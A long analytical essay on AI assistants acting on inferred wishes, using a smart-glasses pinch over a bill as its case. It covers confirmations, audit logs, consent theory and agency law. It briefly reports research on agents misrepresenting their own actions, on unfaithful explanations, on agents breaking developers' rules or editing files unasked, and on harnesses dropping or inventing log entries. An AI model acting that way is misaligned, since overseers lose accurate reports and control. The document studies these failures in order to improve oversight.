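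That is plausible for a menu, but the study was small and its conditions were favourable. All ten participants worked at Google and had used such headsets before. An experimenter triggered each suggestion once the participant was ready, so the study did not measure how annoying a badly timed one would be. The researchers made many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number, and call the results preliminary. The missing correction probably matters little for the differences in effort, which are large.

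The replies did not always work smoothly. The headset software did not provide gaze data, so the prototype used head direction instead and required the wearer to hold it for 3.5 seconds, over four times the dwell time that eye-typing users already find uncomfortable. Even so, half the participants found that they could select an option by accident while reading it, and some looked away on purpose to prevent this. Three participants wanted a sign that the system had registered their reply. For a payment, such a sign would also let the wearer notice if the device had mistaken a glance for a yes.

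None of the scenes involved high stakes, and the study measured how easily people accepted suggestions, not whether they rejected bad ones. Making suggestions easy to accept can conflict with getting people to reject bad ones. Nodding without thinking is pleasant when the suggestion is right, but it is dangerous if the suggestion names the wrong company.

### Approval by habit

People who see the same kind of request often enough stop reading it. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed variations of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to accept when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. The researchers concluded that people had learned from years of compulsory licence screens to click through anything similar.

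Coding agents produce a similar stream of requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure does not show that users approved them without reading. But someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

A confirmation can be worse than useless if the wearer approves it out of habit. Suppose the wearer wants to pay in 70% of the cases where the assistant shows a payment card, always approves those, and approves a fraction *h* of the others by mistake. If reading the card reduces the value by 0.1 and a wrong payment loses 9, as before, the card's expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9*h* − 0.1, or 0.6 − 2.7*h*. This is 0.6 for a wearer who never approves a wrong payment. If the wearer approves more than about 22% of the wrong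 payments, the value is negative, and the assistant would do better not to offer to pay.

The usual reply is that people ignore confirmations that are frequent, alike and mostly pointless, but that a few well-designed ones still work. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's study of more than 25 million browser warnings, gives this some support. Google Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, but less than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. The warnings differed in appearance and in how often they were false alarms, so the study can't isolate the cause.

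*Your Attention Please*, a 2013 experiment by Cristian Bravo-Lillo, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues, tested habit more directly. Participants repeatedly dismissed a dialog with a field that contained nothing useful until doing so became routine. The field then displayed critical information. People who saw versions of the dialog that made them attend to the field before continuing were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog. Because participants formed the habit during the experiment, the result is weaker evidence about habits built up over months.

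For the bill, the same idea means making the wearer check the company and the amount. The designer Donald Norman pointed out that people who confirm a deletion tend to check that they meant to delete something, but overlook which file they named. A card that shows the company and "$84.20" in large type is better than one that shows only "Pay?", which encourages the same mistake. The assistant could also require a gesture that the wearer uses for nothing else, because on the Ray-Ban Display the pinch that would approve a payment also selects everything else.

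### Drafts, delays and undo

A draft and a delayed action both give the wearer time, but only the delayed action goes ahead if the wearer does nothing. A payment that the assistant schedules for tomorrow goes out unless someone cancels it, so silence counts as consent, whereas a draft payment stays unpaid until someone approves it.

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, and the sender can stop it only during that time. This suits mistakes that people notice at once, such as a missing attachment. But someone wearing AI glasses who never meant to instruct the assistant may not know there is anything to stop. Google's *AI patterns*, a design guide for such glasses, recommends letting people interrupt a task by touch, gesture or speech, which also helps only if the wearer knows a task is running.

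A longer delay gives the wearer more chances to notice a mistake. If the bill is due in two weeks, the assistant can schedule the payment and list it in an evening summary. At a probability of 0.7, and if cancelling is as much trouble as answering a question, scheduling the payment is better than doing nothing only if the wearer catches at least 78% of wrong payments in time. They would have to catch 98% for it to do as well as asking first, assuming that asking never leads to an error. Listing a draft payment in the summary instead avoids the risk of a wrong payment, but a forgotten draft can lead to a late fee.

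Undo works best when it restores everything. Deleting an unwanted photograph nearly does, provided the assistant has not already copied or shared it. Getting money back depends on the bank and the recipient, and another bill may go unpaid while the wearer waits. An assistant should therefore count an action as reversible only if the wearer is likely to find out about it and can reverse it alone.

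### Developers' published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should interpret people. An earlier version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

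OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec has a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants.

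*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to the problem of inferred wishes, in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something that the user would care about on reflection, such as that they might regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI wrote this about second thoughts, not ambiguous gestures, but it extends naturally to the bill. A record of nine prompt payments out of ten supports a prediction that the wearer will pay, but the wearer has not yet decided to.

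According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI moved its rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged it to make no practical difference. However, a new root-level rule requires models to treat side effects as real unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Deciding how to act on a pinch over a bill would be one such case.

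*Claude's Constitution*, from Anthropic, relies more on judgement. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". They distinguish what someone wants now from the goal behind it and from standards the person would not think to mention. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an assistant that sees a water bill under the electricity bill should mention it but not pay it.

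Both companies expect models to act on more than the literal request, and both give the final decision to the user. OpenAI's ranked instructions make it clearer who can override what. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept that rules make most sense where errors are serious enough for predictability to be critical. By that standard, strict rules make sense for payments.

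These documents state intentions, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to them. OpenAI's models also fall short. In Lim and Neo's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra edited files in response to plain questions.

### Limits for the electricity bill

A fixed limit applies whatever probability the assistant calculates. The table shows one reasonable set of limits for the kitchen scenario, based on the earlier estimates of how much harm each mistake would do.

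| Action | Least that should authorise it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the print and prepare a draft payment | A glance | No money moves, and the draft can expire |
| Photograph the bill or set a reminder | A glance and a pinch | The wearer can delete either |
| Read the bill aloud | A glance and a pinch | The wearer can stop it, though others may overhear |
| Pay the bill once from the usual account | A confirmation that names payee and amount | Recovering the money may take weeks |
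| Pay in instalments or from a different account | Words, then the same confirmation | A pinch cannot convey the change |
| Pay all future bills automatically | Words, then a confirmation of the terms | The wearer has not seen those bills |

Instead of speaking, the wearer could write the words by hand using the Neural Band, or read and select a sentence. This matters for anyone who can't speak or is with other people. Someone who can't read the card would need to hear the payee and amount.

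The assistant should not be the only thing that enforces these limits. Some models applied written policies reliably in Pochampally's tests, but the coding agents in Tang and colleagues' records often broke rules that developers had stated. A payment service can refuse any transfer that arrives without a grant, which is a permission that names the payee and amount, so a persuasive but mistaken inference would not be enough to move money. The grant can also serve as evidence in a later audit.

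Wearers who find the confirmations tiresome can give a verbal instruction in advance: "When I pinch over a bill from this company for less than $100, pay it from the joint account." A later pinch then has an agreed meaning, so it has only one reading under the uniqueness test. The $100 cap also limits the damage from a misread amount, since it would stop a payment of $842.00, though not one of $94.20.

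## Recording and auditing actions based on inferred wishes

Suppose a wearer pinches with an empty lens and the assistant pays their electricity bill. A month later, the wearer finds the payment on a bank statement and objects that they only wanted a photograph of the bill. If they had typed "photograph this bill", anyone could see the mistake by comparing those words with the payment. The continuation audits of coding agents could make this kind of comparison because the logs included the developers' questions alongside the agents' edits. After the pinch, the log contains the gesture, a picture of the bill and the assistant's conclusion that the wearer wanted to pay. The gesture and the picture are just as consistent with wanting a photograph, so the main evidence that the wearer wanted to pay is the conclusion they dispute.

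Ordinary logs seldom help auditors check whether a user authorised an action. Shi and DiFranzo point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they reviewed, 37 clearly described logs or monitoring, but only four clearly described a checker independent of the agent, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action. The systems may have controls that their public documents leave out.

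### Asking the assistant to explain itself

If an auditor asks the assistant why it paid, its explanation may not give the real reason. A language model produces that explanation in a new computation, from text that already includes the payment. This computation is not guaranteed to use whatever led to the payment, and the model may construct a plausible reason from the outcome alone.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested small open models on multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. Eftekharizadeh cautions that a model might use the sentence in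 its explanation without naming it. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the written explanation omits the cause either way. If a stored habit made the assistant more likely to pay, its explanation could cite the due date instead.

There is also evidence that a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models tried to predict how each would answer a slightly changed question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors and helped more than explanations written by a different model. But 5% to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma involving a group of men and a group of women, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards the four men and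 explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the groups, it chose to swerve.

An explanation can therefore be a fair guide to how a model usually decides but weak evidence of why it made a particular payment. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would show only why the assistant believed the wearer wanted to pay.

Agents' summaries of their own work are also incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports in thousands of coding sessions with the logged actions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which is not a fault in itself because a summary has to be short. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. Some reports are false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users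 described, counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented its own actions. One user later discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

### A record for the electricity bill

Notes the assistant makes before acting are better evidence than a later explanation, because when it writes them it can't know whether anyone will object. The table shows a possible record of a payment in which the assistant asked and the wearer then approved a card.

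| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | One index-finger pinch at 18:42:07, detection score 0.93, bill in view, lens empty | Wristband and glasses |
| Candidates | Pay 1/2, photograph 1/3, reminder 1/8, read aloud 1/24 | Assistant |
| Question and answer | "Pay it?", then a nod, which raised "pay" to 0.99 | Assistant and glasses |
| Source of each argument | Payee and amount inferred from the print, account stored from past payments, date set by default | Assistant |
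| Confirmation | Card with payee, $84.20, joint account and today's date, approved at 18:42:19 | Bank, as a grant |
| Effect | $84.20 left the joint account at 18:42:21 | Bank |
| Ratification | None yet | Wearer, through the bank |

The candidates and their probabilities let an auditor judge the assistant's decision separately from what the wearer actually wanted. "Pay" started at 1/2, far below the 0.95 threshold for paying without a question, so the assistant was right to ask. If it had paid at once, it would have broken its own rule even if the wearer did want to pay. The list of candidates also shows whether the assistant considered a photograph. For agents in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, and to give users a way to inspect what an agent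 did for them.

When the wearer approved the card, all four arguments became a stated wish. The record should still show where each one came from, because a wearer who approves out of habit may not have checked the arguments. If the account is wrong, the auditor can trace it to the stored payments and look for other bills with the same error.

Leaving out one field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the assistant may use only an account the wearer has named or confirmed. If the record has neither the account's source nor a confirmation field, no other entries can show whether the assistant followed the rule. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Auditable Agents*. They also point out that a gap may mean either that a step never happened or that nobody recorded it. When the assistant asks no question, it should therefore enter "no question asked" rather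 than leave the field empty.

Ratification is different, because the wearer may approve the payment days later or never. The field should stay at "none yet" until they do, since silence may mean only that they haven't noticed. (The legal effect of ratification is a separate matter.)

This kind of record-keeping can be fast. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

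### The privacy of the evidence

A log entry of "one index-finger pinch" leaves out any doubt about the gesture. With the raw wrist signal and a few seconds of video, an auditor might see that the wearer was picking up a crumb. But those recordings also expose much more than the pinch. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists first-person video, speech, gaze, location, the layout of the home and health-related cues among the data smart glasses can collect. A gaze record may also show which paragraph of a letter someone kept rereading.

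The number of images saved depends heavily on when the glasses record. A camera that saves one frame per second for 16 hours produces 57,600 images a day. In the earlier wristband example, saving one frame per reported pinch would produce only about 20. *From Seeing to Acting* includes this event-triggered capture among its protections, along with filtering on the device, redaction of faces and screens, and limits on how long data is kept.

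Audit records may also include people near the wearer who have not agreed to be recorded. Most current smart glasses signal recording with a small light, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of tensions between wearers and bystanders. A guest cannot tell from the light that an audit record may keep their face for months. One prototype in the survey by Gao and colleagues uses the wearer's gaze history and voice to infer whom the wearer is interacting with, then masks every other face. This protects bystanders but requires processing more data about the wearer, and it leaves the guest who is talking to the wearer visible.

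A payment record does not need to show anyone's face, so the assistant could crop the picture to the bill. But if the wearer meant the water bill lying next to the electricity bill, a crop around the electricity bill removes the evidence of the mistake. How much raw evidence to keep therefore depends on how much the wearer confirmed. Once they have approved a card that names the payee and amount, a crop is enough. If the assistant acted on inference alone, the glasses could keep the full frame, with faces masked, until the wearer has had a reasonable time to object.

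The picture can stay on the wearer's phone while the record holds only its *hash*, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. In a dispute, the wearer can hand over the picture, and the auditor can use the hash to check that it is the original. The wrist signal contains no images of other people, so there is less reason to delete it quickly.

Different people also need different parts of the record. The bank needs the payee, the amount and the grant, and an engineer investigating false pinches needs the wrist signal, but neither needs to see the kitchen. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for separate purposes, all tied to one identifier for the action so that they can't become inconsistent.

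### Who writes the record

Even a detailed record is weak evidence if the party under examination is the only one that wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents. In all of them, the only writer of the record was the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes its commands to other programs.

Such records can be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one command at a time. When a model sent three commands in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single command, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records omitted replies for this reason or one other, although each record looked complete.

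Signing the record does not prevent a harness from leaving out or inventing material. In a *hash chain*, each new entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so later changes can be detected. Dai and colleagues made a harness with a hash chain leave out or invent material as it ran. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

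Careful readers also missed more than half of the alterations when the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had much better results when they kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model and compared it with the record. They detected 64 of 66 alterations this way and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

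The bank can provide a second record of the grant and the payment for the electricity bill, but there is no obvious independent source for a second record of the pinch. Meta makes the Neural Band, the glasses and the assistant, so agreement among their logs is weaker evidence than agreement between Meta's logs and the bank's. An outside ledger could also prove that the assistant gave "pay" a probability of 1/2 at 18:42, but not that 1/2 was a sensible figure for this wearer.

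### Claims that an auditor can check

A company might claim that its assistant "pays only the bills people want paid". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an October 2026 chapter by Zhao and colleagues, lists what such a claim needs before anyone can check it. The claim must specify a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. All of this has to be fixed before the auditor reaches a verdict.

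An auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show a single violation. It is *supported* only if evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm's agent emails documents and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". They restate the claim more precisely: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must first approve a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes one log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

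One email complied. All three records list the same recipient and attachment, and the server's log shows that a user approved the grant four seconds before delivery. Another email went to a press address. The agent's log shows that someone confirmed it in the chat window, but the server has no record of a matching grant. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim about the whole month.

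The agent's log lists no grant for a third email, and the server's log for that hour was lost. The verdict on that email is undecidable, because a missing record doesn't prove that there was no grant. The gateway also recorded a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log, although the log's signature and hash chain are valid. The verdict on this email is also undecidable, because the agent may have sent it by another route, its log entry may have been dropped, or a person may have used the same account.

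The chat confirmation does not prove authorisation, because the agent's own interface wrote it. It shows only that the interface logged a click under someone's account. In the 2018 Echo case, for example, a log of the misheard confirmation would have wrongly recorded that the couple approved the message. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft internet standard for agent identity, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and need a link to a grant from the authorisation server.

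Zhao and colleagues also prove that the agent's log alone can't support a claim such as "every email sent in March had a grant." The log would be the same if the agent had sent one more email without a grant and left it out, so no reliable rule can use the log alone to tell whether the claim is true. The proof assumes that independent writers are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent material, so real records may be harder to judge than those in the model. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a working system.

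In the kitchen example, a checkable claim would be that every payment the assistant made from the joint account in December fell under a grant that named the payee and amount, and that the account holder had approved beforehand. This could be checked against the bank's records. It is much narrower than the original claim about the bills people want paid. If the wearer approved a card without reading it, the payment satisfies the narrower claim but may not be one the wearer wanted.

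Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the records cannot establish what the person understood or intended. This follows from the argument about the two versions of March. One wearer pinches and approves the card because they want to pay, while another does the same because they think they are saving a photograph. Their records are identical, so no rule based only on those records can distinguish the two wearers.

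### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the copy of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, according to Zhao and colleagues. A log of confirmations is not evidence that overseers can do either.

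Both duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. These dates come from an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The date for regulated products was previously 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026).

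Neither article is likely to cover paying the electricity bill. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, but nothing like paying a household bill. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The same glasses could fall under the rules if, for instance, an employer used them to help manage staff.

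Even where Article 12 applies, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Its detailed list of minimum records covers only certain biometric systems, and includes the times of each use and the people who verified the results. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people work with AI systems, because many failures arise in how people delegate to, supervise and correct those systems. It proposes also logging changes of authority, signs of whether the two sides understood each other, attempts to repair misunderstandings, and who made the final decision. Most of these have a counterpart in the record for the bill.

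### Testing which evidence an action depends on

The record lists past payments as the source of the account, but the assistant wrote that entry itself. ProvenanceGuard can trace a value to a permitted source, though the model may have relied on something else that happened to contain the same value. An auditor can test which source the model relied on by changing the evidence and rerunning the decision.

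Liao, Huang and colleagues published such a test in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (July 2026). They prepared 450 tasks, each with a single correct next action, and added to each a statement that either supported that action or competed with it by pointing to a different one. If the correct action was to exchange an item, a competing statement might be that the agent should cancel the order. They gave the models each statement twice, once labeled as coming from a trusted source and once as coming from an untrusted one, and kept everything else the same.

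Across five open models, changing the label altered the audited part of the action in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting cases. The rate in competing cases ranged from 0.8% for Qwen3-4B to 15.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the average doesn't describe any one model well.

A model should give less weight to a source that has no authority, so some response to the label is desirable and these percentages are not error rates. When a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of answers changed from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The models still gave untrusted statements some weight. They made errors in 9.5% of cases with an untrusted competing statement, compared with 6.7% with no added statement.

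A second test deals more directly with stale habits. In one task, an airline customer had asked for two bags, but an old stored preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the current request, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. The same pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. An assistant may therefore pay from the right account when it has current evidence but switch to an old one when that evidence is missing.

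The test depends on deciding which evidence may determine which part of an action, and people did not fully agree on that. Three outside annotators classified 2,400 combinations of evidence and action as valid, invalid, neutral or excluded. Their agreement was 67%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their consensus matched the researchers' own labels 79% of the time. These disagreements matter more for the test with missing evidence, which used the researchers' labels to choose what to remove, than for the 5.4% and 1.7% figures, which come from changing only the source label.

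For a pinch over a bill, the main limitation of Liao and colleagues' study is the choice of tasks. They excluded ambiguous goals, missing details and cases with several equally acceptable actions, and a pinch with an empty lens involves all three. Their results therefore can't show how often an assistant relies on the wrong evidence when it has to infer the wish itself. The labels were also only text in the prompt, whereas a real assistant would receive stored payments and camera images through different channels.

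An auditor could still adapt the method by rerunning the decision about the bill without the stored payments. If the assistant then chooses a photograph instead of paying, its original choice depended on the payment habit, whatever explanation it gave. This comparison doesn't require a correct answer, so it works even when the goal is ambiguous. But it can't show whether the habit should have influenced the choice, and it requires keeping the context of the decision, which creates privacy risks.

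### Asking people afterwards

Asking the wearer is the only direct way to learn whether they wanted an action. Complaints are a poor substitute because, as with the coding agents, they don't give an error rate. An auditor can select actions at random and, within a few hours of each one, ask the wearer whether they wanted it.

If a proportion *p* of all actions are misreadings, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

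*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor finds no misreadings in 300 actions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.99%. When there are no misreadings, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions checked. If three of the 300 are misreadings, the observed rate is 1% and the upper bound rises to about 2.6%.

That bound applies only to the mixture of actions in the sample. If 280 of the 300 actions were photographs and 20 were payments, and none were wrong, the upper bound on the error rate for payments would be 14%. Because wrong payments do the most harm, the auditor should sample payments separately. One household might take years to make 300 payments, so the sample would have to cover many households. It could then miss a small group that the assistant always misreads, such as wearers whose landlords pay their bills. If that group accounted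 for one payment in 200, a sample of 300 would include none of its payments 22% of the time.

The sample should also include signals the assistant did not act on. Otherwise an assistant could score perfectly by acting only on the easiest cases. If the record includes probabilities, the auditor can also check them against the answers.

Answers can be wrong because people forget what they meant by a gesture that took a second, and they may fill the gap with whatever seems reasonable now. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly manipulated. A wearer who learns that the assistant paid the bill might likewise decide they had meant to pay it all along. The auditor should therefore show the picture of the bill and ask what the person wanted before revealing what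 the assistant did. Asking on the same day helps, but not if the wearer had no definite wish when they pinched.

Politeness causes errors in the same direction. Someone may answer "that's fine" about an unwanted photograph because it did no harm, or because the question comes in the assistant's friendly voice. If people report only 60% of unwanted actions, a sample of 300 with none reported puts the upper limit on the true rate at 0.99% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. Someone other than the assistant should ask the question, and the possible answers should include "I didn't want this, but I don't mind." To estimate how often people agree out of politeness, an auditor could ask about a few actions that never took place and count how many people claim to have wanted them. Participants would have to consent in advance to being asked some questions like this.

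Actions the wearer didn't notice are harder to audit. Someone who unknowingly set a reminder by picking up a crumb won't remember giving an instruction, so the answer choices should include "I didn't ask for anything". If the assistant's log omits an action, the auditor won't know to ask about it. For payments, the auditor can sample from the bank's list instead. Photographs and reminders usually leave no trace outside the assistant's system, so the auditor has to rely on that system's list of actions.

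## Who is responsible when the inferred wish was wrong

If an audit finds that a wearer never wanted the assistant to pay the electricity bill, someone still has to bear the cost. Who bears it depends largely on whether the wearer agreed to the payment, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about what agreeing involves.

### Theories of consent

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of lending a car, which releases the borrower from a duty not to take it.

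On the *mental state view*, people consent by inwardly waiving their claim against someone doing something. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, defends this view and treats signals only as evidence of consent, although a signal can affect how culpable someone is for acting on it. On the *behavioural view*, people must also communicate the waiver, or at least try to. Hurtig quotes a strong version from John Kleinig, who holds that "a communicative act must have occurred" before anyone's moral position changes. Goodin (2024), in *Consent as an act of commitment*, describes consent as two acts, one mental and one outward. A few theorists treat consent as behaviour alone, according to *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (2022).

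Suppose the wearer wanted the bill paid but gave no signal, and the assistant paid it because the wearer usually pays bills promptly. Even on the mental state view, wanting the payment is not consent. Renzo imagines a device that reliably detects people's desires. If the device shows that someone would like to be kissed, it is still not permissible to kiss them, because they may decide not to allow it. On the mental state view, then, the wearer consented only if they had also decided to let the assistant pay. The behavioural view would also require them to have signalled that decision.

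Suppose the wearer pinched by accident while picking up a crumb. They waived nothing, so they did not consent on the mental state view. They did not consent on the behavioural view either, because picking up a crumb is not an attempt to communicate.

| What consent requires | Wearer silently decided to allow the payment | Wearer pinched by accident |
|---|---|---|
| A state of mind | Consent | No consent |
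| An inner state or act and an outward one | No consent | No consent |
| Outward behaviour alone | No consent | Consent, if an accidental movement counts |
| A state of mind that the other party responds to (Renzo) | "Defective" consent | No consent |

The dispute over whether a silent decision counts as consent is about what consent is for. Renzo reports Victor Tadros's argument that people who consent are trying to change what someone else may treat as an option, which they can't try to do without communicating. Renzo replies with the example of a parent who watches on a security camera as an estranged son takes money from the car. The parent can't contact the son but decides to allow it so that it won't be theft. Renzo admits that not everyone will see this as consent. Neil Manson's *Permissive consent* objects on different grounds to the view that consent is a mental state, arguing that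 consent changes other people's reasons for acting in a distinctively "robust" way.

In Renzo's own account, full consent also requires the other party to respond to signs of the person's decision. If they don't, the consent is defective, which means the act is permitted but the person may still be owed an apology, an explanation or even compensation. Renzo borrows an example from Mollie Gerver in which Katya wants to reinforce an absent neighbour's porch before a hurricane and infers that the neighbour would agree, since most people care about their porches. She may well be right to go ahead, but Renzo does not count this as consent, because she would have drawn the same inference if the neighbour had decided to refuse.

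An assistant that pays out of habit is in Katya's position. It would also have paid on the one occasion when the wearer had decided to wait. Better predictions would not remove the objection, because Renzo thinks respecting each actual decision matters more than being right most often. Someone who cares mainly about how often people get what they want could disagree and accept an accurate enough prediction in place of a signal. But the case for acting without consent is weaker at the kitchen table than before the hurricane, because the assistant can ask the wearer.

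### The law of agency

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, relies on what the parties expressed because courts can't observe a silent decision. Under the American Law Institute's summary of US law, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship begins when one person, the *principal*, shows that they agree to have another person act on their behalf and under their control, and that person agrees to do so.

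An agent has *actual authority* if they reasonably believe, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants the act done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024) divides this into two tests: whether the belief is reasonable, and whether it rests on what the principal expressed. An unexpressed wish fails the second test. An accidental pinch could in principle pass both, because authority does not require the principal to have meant what the agent understood. But fewer than half of the reported pinches in the earlier wristband example were deliberate, so a human agent who paid a bill because of one such pinch could hardly call the belief reasonable.

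Authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook illustrates the limits with a request to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't have to say which way to turn the wrench, but hasn't asked for a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Similarly, "pay this" would let an agent use the usual account but not set up automatic payments for every future bill.

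An agent without actual authority can still bind a principal. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that this happens when a third party reasonably believes in the agent's authority because of something the principal said or did. If a wearer has linked an assistant to a bank account, the bank may have good reason to trust the assistant's instructions.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards. This *ratification* gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. A principal can ratify through conduct, such as keeping the benefit, but only if they know the important facts. A wearer who hasn't opened the bank statement has therefore not ratified the payment by staying silent.

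The analogy with a human agent fails when the wearer wants compensation. A principal can sue a human agent who exceeded their authority. A computer program "cannot be an agent" in law, as Kleinberger (2011) puts it, and it has no money to pay damages.

The maker's choice of priors for the assistant also matters. A human agent may misunderstand only once, but a prior that favours payment causes the same mistake for every wearer whose landlord pays the bills. The more useful test is therefore whether it was reasonable to sell an assistant that pays on such weak evidence. Unlike the program, the maker is a legal person and could agree to be the wearer's agent, though its terms of service may say it isn't.

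### Mistaken purchases

Suppose the wearer pinches over an advertisement, and the assistant buys a $60 kettle. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA treats software as the tool of the person who uses it. Two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

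Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo a mistake made in dealing with another person's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the mistake, follow any instructions to return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. A shop can't remove this right through its terms. The section still appeared in Massachusetts General Court's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* in May 2026.

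The section would help a wearer who pinched by accident at a shop's own gesture-controlled checkout if it had no confirmation screen. It probably would not help with the kettle order, because the wearer was dealing with their own assistant. The commentary leaves errors by the software itself to other law, including the law of mistake. The law of mistake usually protects a mistaken buyer only if the seller had reason to know of the error or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A shop that received an ordinary order had no reason to know of the error.

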